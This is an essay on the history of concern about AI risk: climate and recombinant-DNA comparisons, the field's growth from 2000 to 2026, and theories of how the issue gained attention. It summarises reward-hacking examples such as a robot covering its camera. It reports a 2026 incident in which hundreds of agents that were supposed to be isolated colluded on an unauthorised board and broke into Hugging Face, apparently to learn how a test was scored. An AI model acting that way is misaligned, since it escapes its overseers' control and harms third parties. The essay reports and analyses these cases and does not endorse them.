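| An existing discipline with its own budgets | Meteorology and oceanography | AI was two years old, with a few small projects | Well-funded laboratories, with no programme on control | A large industry, with no programme on control |
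| Models people could check | Estimates of warming from two independent teams by 1979 | None of how people might lose control | Good's argument, in words | Still only arguments in words |
| Agencies that cooperated across borders | Weather services, since the nineteenth century | None | Researchers' conferences, but no official body | National programmes that competed, such as those of Britain and Japan |
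| Governments that wanted control of the advice | Yes, by 1988 | No | No; Britain's 1973 review was about whether to fund AI | No |

The second row is the closest parallel, since AI did become a well-funded discipline. The first row is probably the most important. Chess programs improved steadily, but nobody could tell whether a stronger program brought the loss of control any nearer. Without such a measurement, it would have been hard to build a model, and an international agency would have had little data to collect.

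A single comparison cannot show how much each of the five factors mattered alone, especially because they reinforced one another. Keeling's record might have ended in the 1960s without the agencies, for example, and the agencies would have had much less to discuss without his record.

### How far the comparison holds

This history makes some explanations for the neglect of machines look weaker, because climate research had the same troubles. It had false alarms. The world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century, and in the 1970s some journalists speculated about an ice age, according to Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change*. Its early models were weak, and its enemies were far more powerful than Wiener's. In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the Energy Department's funding for carbon dioxide measurements, and backed down only after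 Representative Al Gore held an embarrassing hearing. When delegates met to write the IPCC's rules, lobbyists linked to fossil fuel companies advised oil-producing countries. Climate research survived all this, so failed forecasts, weak technology and hostile interests can't fully explain why research on controlling machines never started.

A more serious difficulty is that carbon dioxide was already rising in 1958, while the danger from thinking machines depended on an invention that might never come. This probably explains much of the contrast. Warming was hard to see even in the 1980s, but scientists could measure its cause. People who worried about Good's machine had no such early sign, and McCarthy thought building one might take another Einstein. The difference is smaller for Wiener's warning, because learning programs existed by 1960 and somebody could have measured how far they strayed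 from their owners' purposes.

The climate institutions also failed to bring emissions down. The Toronto conference had called for a cut of about 20 per cent from the 1988 level by 2005, but by then the world's emissions were more than a third above that level. Scientists had studied the problem for decades, but governments had done little about it. Governments did much better with the gases that destroy the ozone layer, which they agreed to restrict in 1987. Scientists had reached agreement about ozone faster, pictures of the hole over Antarctica alarmed the public, and much less money was at stake. If a research field on machine control had existed in the 1970s, it might, like climate science, have taught people a great deal without changing what companies built.

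### Asilomar, 1975

In genetics, scientists acted on a warning before any harm had occurred. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease or cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards, with stricter ones for riskier experiments. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of the research, made this approach mandatory for the laboratories it funded.

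The biologists acted before any accident had happened, which shows that people can heed a warning about an uncertain danger. But they already had the technique, and they could list the experiments that worried them. They could copy containment methods from laboratories that handled dangerous germs, and they could breed weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Their funder could also enforce the rules. AI researchers in 1975 could not have named an experiment to stop, and their main funder, the Defense Department, had no safeguard to require.

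## How AI risk became a recognised subject after 2000

By the early 2000s, a few people had organised to work on controlling thinking machines. They had little money and hardly any support from AI researchers until 2012, when deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on a great deal of data, began to transform AI. AI risk became a recognised research subject around 2015, once the machines had improved enough that well-known researchers joined the work. Most governments paid it little attention before 2023.

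### Joy's essay and the Singularity Institute

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that had until then championed digital technology, published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) recalled that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but began to worry in 1998 when Ray Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, told him they might arrive soon.

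Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage that troubled Joy even more. According to the passage, people would let machines make more of their decisions because the results were better, until society grew so complicated that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy learned only when he turned the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. *Life* had attributed a very similar idea to Minsky in 1970. Joy's main addition was that robots might copy themselves, which he contrasted with a bomb that explodes only once.

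Within weeks, two researchers connected with Xerox replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Brown and Duguid (2000) pointed out that protesters, regulators and treaties had slowed nuclear power almost to a stop, and expected similar forces to restrain other technologies. They called worries about robots "premature", because robots could not learn in any significant way and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. In 1963 Claude Shannon had given much the same reason for not worrying, and it was still a fair description of the machines in 2000.

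The other beginning, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attracted far less notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky's writings had circulated on the Extropians' mailing list, so part of that discussion now had an organisation with an office and a legal purpose.

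The institute now called MIRI at first aimed to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people. Between 2000 and 2003, according to its own history, Yudkowsky recognised the problem of giving such machines human values. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, dates the institute's shift to safety to 2005. In either case, the founders made the shift because of an argument, since no machine of the time could have alarmed them.

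By the mid-2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom was running a second group, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied several threats to human survival. Both groups relied on modest sums from a few private donors, and MIRI's largest donor was the technology investor Peter Thiel. Their work was the first continuing research on controlling thinking machines. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of the people at either institute had a background in technical AI research, which may explain why AI researchers paid the work so little attention.

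### The sceptical panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. The panel held its final meeting at Asilomar in February 2009, partly to allude to the biologists who had met there in 1975. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had needed to deal urgently with a new technique, whereas AI had made steady progress that its own researchers called somewhat disappointing.

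One of the AAAI panel's three subgroups discussed loss of control. The panel doubted that it would happen on a large scale, and suggested telling the public this and turning attention to shorter-term problems. But it also asked for research on how to understand and verify the range of a complex system's possible behaviour. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could use technical work to judge how likely one was. Michie's group at the Villa Serbelloni had agreed on much less. The AAAI panel identified a subject that computer scientists could study, although it had no grants to offer them.

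The panel's co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, later wrote in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had thought them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This case fits the isolation explanation better than Wiener's does, because the people giving the warnings were outsiders to the field. But it doesn't show that the panel would have believed the same warnings from a colleague.

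### Why researchers changed their minds

About five years after the panel, Selman saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers. He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had built planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing could. Selman said that even Stanley, Stanford's self-driving car of 2005, had driven around "blind". Once programs could recognise what was in front of them, all the older techniques became more useful.

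He also listed deep learning. Its central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed computers and datasets several orders of magnitude larger than those available then, and many researchers had given up on them in the meantime. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also spending on a scale without precedent in the field.

Selman's reasons do not include any book, argument or conference. His list is one man's view, but he had helped lead the sceptics and knew many of the people who changed their minds. He still doubted that machines could understand language. He gave the example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A program has to work out that "it" means the table. Michie had described the same sort of difficulty in 1973, so researchers became more worried even though one of the classic obstacles had not been overcome.

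In 2014 Horvitz built on the panel by persuading Stanford to host a hundred-year study of AI and society that would issue a report every five years. His framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), listed eighteen topics, including loss of control. He expected delays in putting AI to good use to remain more important than such fears. But he thought people's anxieties deserved study even if they proved unwarranted, because research could either calm them or show what to do.

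Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year, after more than a decade of exchanges with people at MIRI. Campos and Schiff credit it with making the risks much better known. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "our biggest existential threat" that year. The book and the advances in perception probably influenced different people. Selman was explaining why researchers had changed their minds, and the same arguments had been available to them for years.

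### Puerto Rico and the money

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico for about 80 researchers, business leaders and experts in law, economics and ethics. Almost everyone there signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists among the first signatories the president of AAAI, all three founders of the company DeepMind, the AI professor Stuart Russell, Horvitz, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser.

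Horvitz and Yudkowsky signed the same letter six years after Horvitz's panel had wanted to reassure the public about people like Yudkowsky. The letter's wording made this easier, because a researcher who thought an intelligence explosion very unlikely could still want AI to be robust. The panel had also already asked for research on verifying how systems behave. The signatures therefore show more agreement on what to study than on how great the danger was.

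Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER 2015). In *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) counts nearly 300 applications. In July, 37 teams won a total of $7 million from Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. She was promoting her employer's success, but the number of applications is good evidence of demand, whereas in the 1970s Michie could hardly interest a dozen people in a second meeting.

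Much larger sums followed, though not all went to safety. In December 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and other donors promised $1 billion to OpenAI, which intended to build machines that outperform people at most valuable work and to ensure that everyone benefited. Open Philanthropy started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023. It had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, came to dominate the field's funding.

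### Five problems that people could work on

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and other researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes it as the paper that turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda of five problems. Each problem has a counterpart in the older warnings.

| Problem | How a cleaning robot might show it | An earlier case |
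|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because going round takes longer | Wiener's bottle factory, which meets its target and ruins its owner |
| Reward hacking | It covers its camera so that it sees no dirt | McCarthy's machine that controls whoever presses its reward button |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner cannot check every room | Wiener's operators, who learn too late what a fast machine is doing |
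| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Wiener's military machine, which cannot practise on real nuclear wars |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from an office on a factory floor | Samuel's checkers program, whose scoring worked less well late in the game |

These matches show that most of the ideas had been in circulation for over forty years, though they are easy to find in hindsight and don't show that anyone in 2016 was following Wiener or McCarthy. By 2016 the experiment, the laboratory and the audience, in Fujimura's terms, were finally in place too. Researchers had learning systems that failed in these ways when they trained them, and colleagues who wanted the failures fixed because companies were starting to sell the systems.

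Campos and Schiff say that work of this kind brought AI safety into mainstream universities. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise dates the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when organisations were adopting AI. The five problems led to research on alignment, on restraining systems that might misbehave, and on interpreting the inner workings of neural networks.

### The spring of 2023

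OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let the general public talk to a capable machine. *Attention on existential risk from AI* lists the events that followed in quick succession. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most advanced systems, and a week later Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development altogether. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

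Within days of the warning from AI's pioneers, President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cited it and agreed to work together on AI safety, according to Critch and Russell. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase about extinction to the European Parliament, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). The United States set up an AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for some harms. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

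| Date | Event | Who acted | Who paid | Highest degree of heeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Joy's essay | A software executive | Nobody; Joy had a job at Sun | Answered |
| July 2000 | Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses | A few private donors | Worked on, by a handful of people |
| 2008–09 | AAAI panel | Leading AI researchers | AAAI commissioned it | Answered |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | His institute at Oxford | Answered, by a much larger audience |
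| January 2015 | Puerto Rico meeting and letter | The Future of Life Institute and its guests | Musk, then Open Philanthropy | Worked on, in universities |
| 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | AI researchers | Mainly the companies that employed them | Worked on |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety and its signatories | Donors to the centre | Acted on, in part |

### Organisation before capability

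Organised work on AI risk began before deep learning's breakthrough in 2012. By then MIRI was twelve years old, Bostrom's institute was well established, and LessWrong was a busy forum. No advance in AI had prompted their founding. The large grants, famous allies and technical agenda all came later.

Expert systems were a commercial success in the 1980s, but no organisation was devoted to controlling AI, and no field formed around the problem. From 2000 to 2012 there were such organisations but no great advance in the machines, and only a small community formed, which AI researchers mostly ignored. The organisations and a great advance were both present only after 2012. Expert systems were much less alarming than machines that learn to see, so the comparison can't prove that organisation was necessary, but it makes it hard to believe that either organisation or technical progress was enough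 alone.

The organisers also helped bring about the advances they feared. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million. Some people in the field think this grant sped up dangerous research. Others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety at OpenAI.

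### Four theories of how a problem gains attention

Sociologists and political scientists have several explanations for how a neglected problem gains attention. Four of these explanations lead to different predictions about these dates.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments take up a problem when three separate streams meet: problems people have noticed, proposals specialists have been working on for their own reasons, and political moods and changes of office. Now and then an event opens a "policy window", and people with a proposal ready push it through before the window closes. The theory predicts long quiet periods, then sudden action based on ideas that already existed.

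This describes 2023 well. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the problem visible, and people who had been discussing it for twenty years had a letter, a statement and proposals for testing ready within months. It fits some governments less well. Xi Jinping had called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2018, and the European Union was already preparing its AI Act, largely to protect people's safety and rights. Kingdon's theory is also about governments, so it does little to explain why a research field took shape in 2015.

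The political scientist Peter Haas gave the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts, its best-known form in 1992. He argued that officials turn to such a network when they face a technical question they don't understand. If he is right, the network should form first and then gain influence when officials feel uncertain.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, apply Haas's term "epistemic community" to AI safety. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and found that these activities reinforced one another and spread the community's members through companies, universities and policy organisations. Events followed the order Haas would expect, and in 2024 the European Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a leading scientist who had signed the 2023 statement, to chair a working group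 on its code of practice.

The community had shared beliefs and methods for more than a decade before officials took any interest, but it lacked the recognised expertise that Haas's definition requires. Ahmed and colleagues use a looser definition that does not require it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads their study as showing a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has more influence over policy than its size would suggest. The reputation that officials could recognise came largely from people such as Hinton and Bengio, who had earned it by building neural networks.

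That is close to what the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross argued in 2005. They held that new scientific movements tend to arise when high-status researchers are unhappy with their field's direction. The movements succeed if they can get jobs, money and places to recruit, and if they describe their ideas in terms that appeal to colleagues. The theory does not explain the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, because its founders had almost no standing among scientists. It explains events from 2015 better than the other three theories do. Prominent allies joined, grants followed, and Berkeley opened a Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016. A conference at Asilomar in January 2017 produced a set of principles, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that several thousand AI researchers signed them. The organisers' phrase "robust and beneficial" also appealed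 to researchers because it sounded like good engineering.

The movement then funded places where it could recruit. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to launch an initiative on existential risk at Stanford and supported dozens of student clubs elsewhere. Frickel and Gross can't explain why the prominent allies came in 2015 and not in 2009, when Horvitz had the same standing and had read about the same ideas. For that, we have to rely on Selman's answer that machines had begun to see and hear.

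The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed in 1988 that social problems compete for attention in institutions such as newspapers, legislatures and foundations, each of which can deal with only a limited number at once. Dramatic and novel problems win attention, but people tire of them. On this account, attention to AI risk should rise and fall sharply, and any attention it gains should come at the expense of other problems.

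Public attention to AI risk fell after 2023, although the subject was evidently well established in laboratories and foundations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions, and that campaigners were now paying popular video makers to reach everybody else. One group, ControlAI, whose head spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public", sponsored an episode of a science programme that drew 1.8 million views.

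### The break-in, the resignations and the accord

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This seems related to McCarthy's worry about the reward button.

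In its newsletter of 1 August, the Future of Life Institute called the loss of control at OpenAI an urgent "warning shot" and reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk.

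On 29 September several companies signed with President Trump the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). This counts as acting on a warning, but weakly, because the commitments are voluntary and none of the deadlines had arrived by early December.

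Some of the politics came before the break-in became public, so this was not simply a case of an accident alarming the staff, the staff alarming the public and the public moving the president. The Future of Life Institute had already reported in its June and July newsletters that Illinois had passed what it called America's strongest AI safety bill, that Trump had signed an executive order on AI, and that AI companies were giving their views on a pause. With so many events in a few months, nobody can say how much Coxon's resignation added to the effect of the incident.

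Older cases offer limited evidence that capability mattered most for starting research. Weizenbaum's dissent in 1976, when machines were weak, started no research programme. Between 2012 and 2016 the field grew without a dramatic accident or a famous resignation, mainly because machines were improving. Incidents and insiders seem to have mattered more for public attention and timing, but they depend on capability too. Weak agents could not have broken into Hugging Face, and few people would have listened if Hinton had resigned over much weaker programs.

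Dissenters have also had a slower influence, by founding new organisations. Amodei and Christiano, who had each led OpenAI's safety team, both left after 2020. Amodei co-founded Anthropic as a competitor, and Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, from which grew METR, the body that investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026. Anthropic is harder to judge. Some in the field regard it and OpenAI as more careful than their rivals, and others blame both for speeding up the race.

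Hinton gave up his job before he spoke out, as we would expect if salaries kept researchers quiet, but the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement while still in their jobs. Researchers also faced smaller pressures. Yampolskiy mentions that after a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a dangerous AI, senior researchers who feared for AI research funding contacted its writers.

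### Whether extreme risk crowds out present harms

Critics think the field has become too successful and would prefer governments and researchers to deal with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results. They found many bold claims with little support, a habit of describing AI as if it were a rival person, and hardly any discussion of who owns the machines or how people use them. They want to move attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies and states use AI now.

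Others object to who makes decisions about AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes the field as an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities. It argues that the community's focus on catastrophe has shaped AI companies' published safety frameworks, which the companies wrote internally without consulting the public. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more sympathetic but partly agrees, saying that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Critics also still mock the warnings by comparing them to films. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, begin their criticism of the 2023 statement by calling superintelligent AI a "well-known Hollywood plotline".

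Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies talk about future risks to distract from awkward questions about their products. He sees the same aim, pursued differently, in the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to fight regulation by asking for more research. Yampolskiy also compares AI companies to tobacco companies, but because he expects them to deny the danger. If self-interest can explain both warnings and denials, we can learn little about a company's motives from its warnings about AI, and more from whether it accepts rules that cost it money.

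The evidence mostly indicates that concern about present harms did not shrink as concern about extinction grew. It should have shrunk if attention were a fixed quantity, as the simplest reading of Hilgartner and Bosk suggests. Campos and Schiff find that large sections on ethics are overwhelmingly common in government documents on AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, opened in November 2017, within about a year of the centre at Berkeley. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no sign that reading about extinction made people less concerned about present harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI* also concludes that extinction risk probably did not distract from present harms in 2023, though it appeared on a forum for effective altruists, who would like this to be true. ChatGPT seems to have increased the total attention people gave to AI, so both subjects could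 gain.

Legislative time and funding are also scarce, as public attention is. A legislature can take up only a few technology bills a year, and critics cited by Bareis and colleagues say that proposals like California's steered the American debate towards speculative threats. The $330 million from Open Philanthropy funded students, fellowships and conferences that might have served other causes. Whether this took resources away from work on present harms depends on what the donors and students would have done instead, a question effective altruists routinely ask about their own grants. Some of the money would probably have gone to global health or animal welfare, and some of the students would probably have taken ordinary software jobs.
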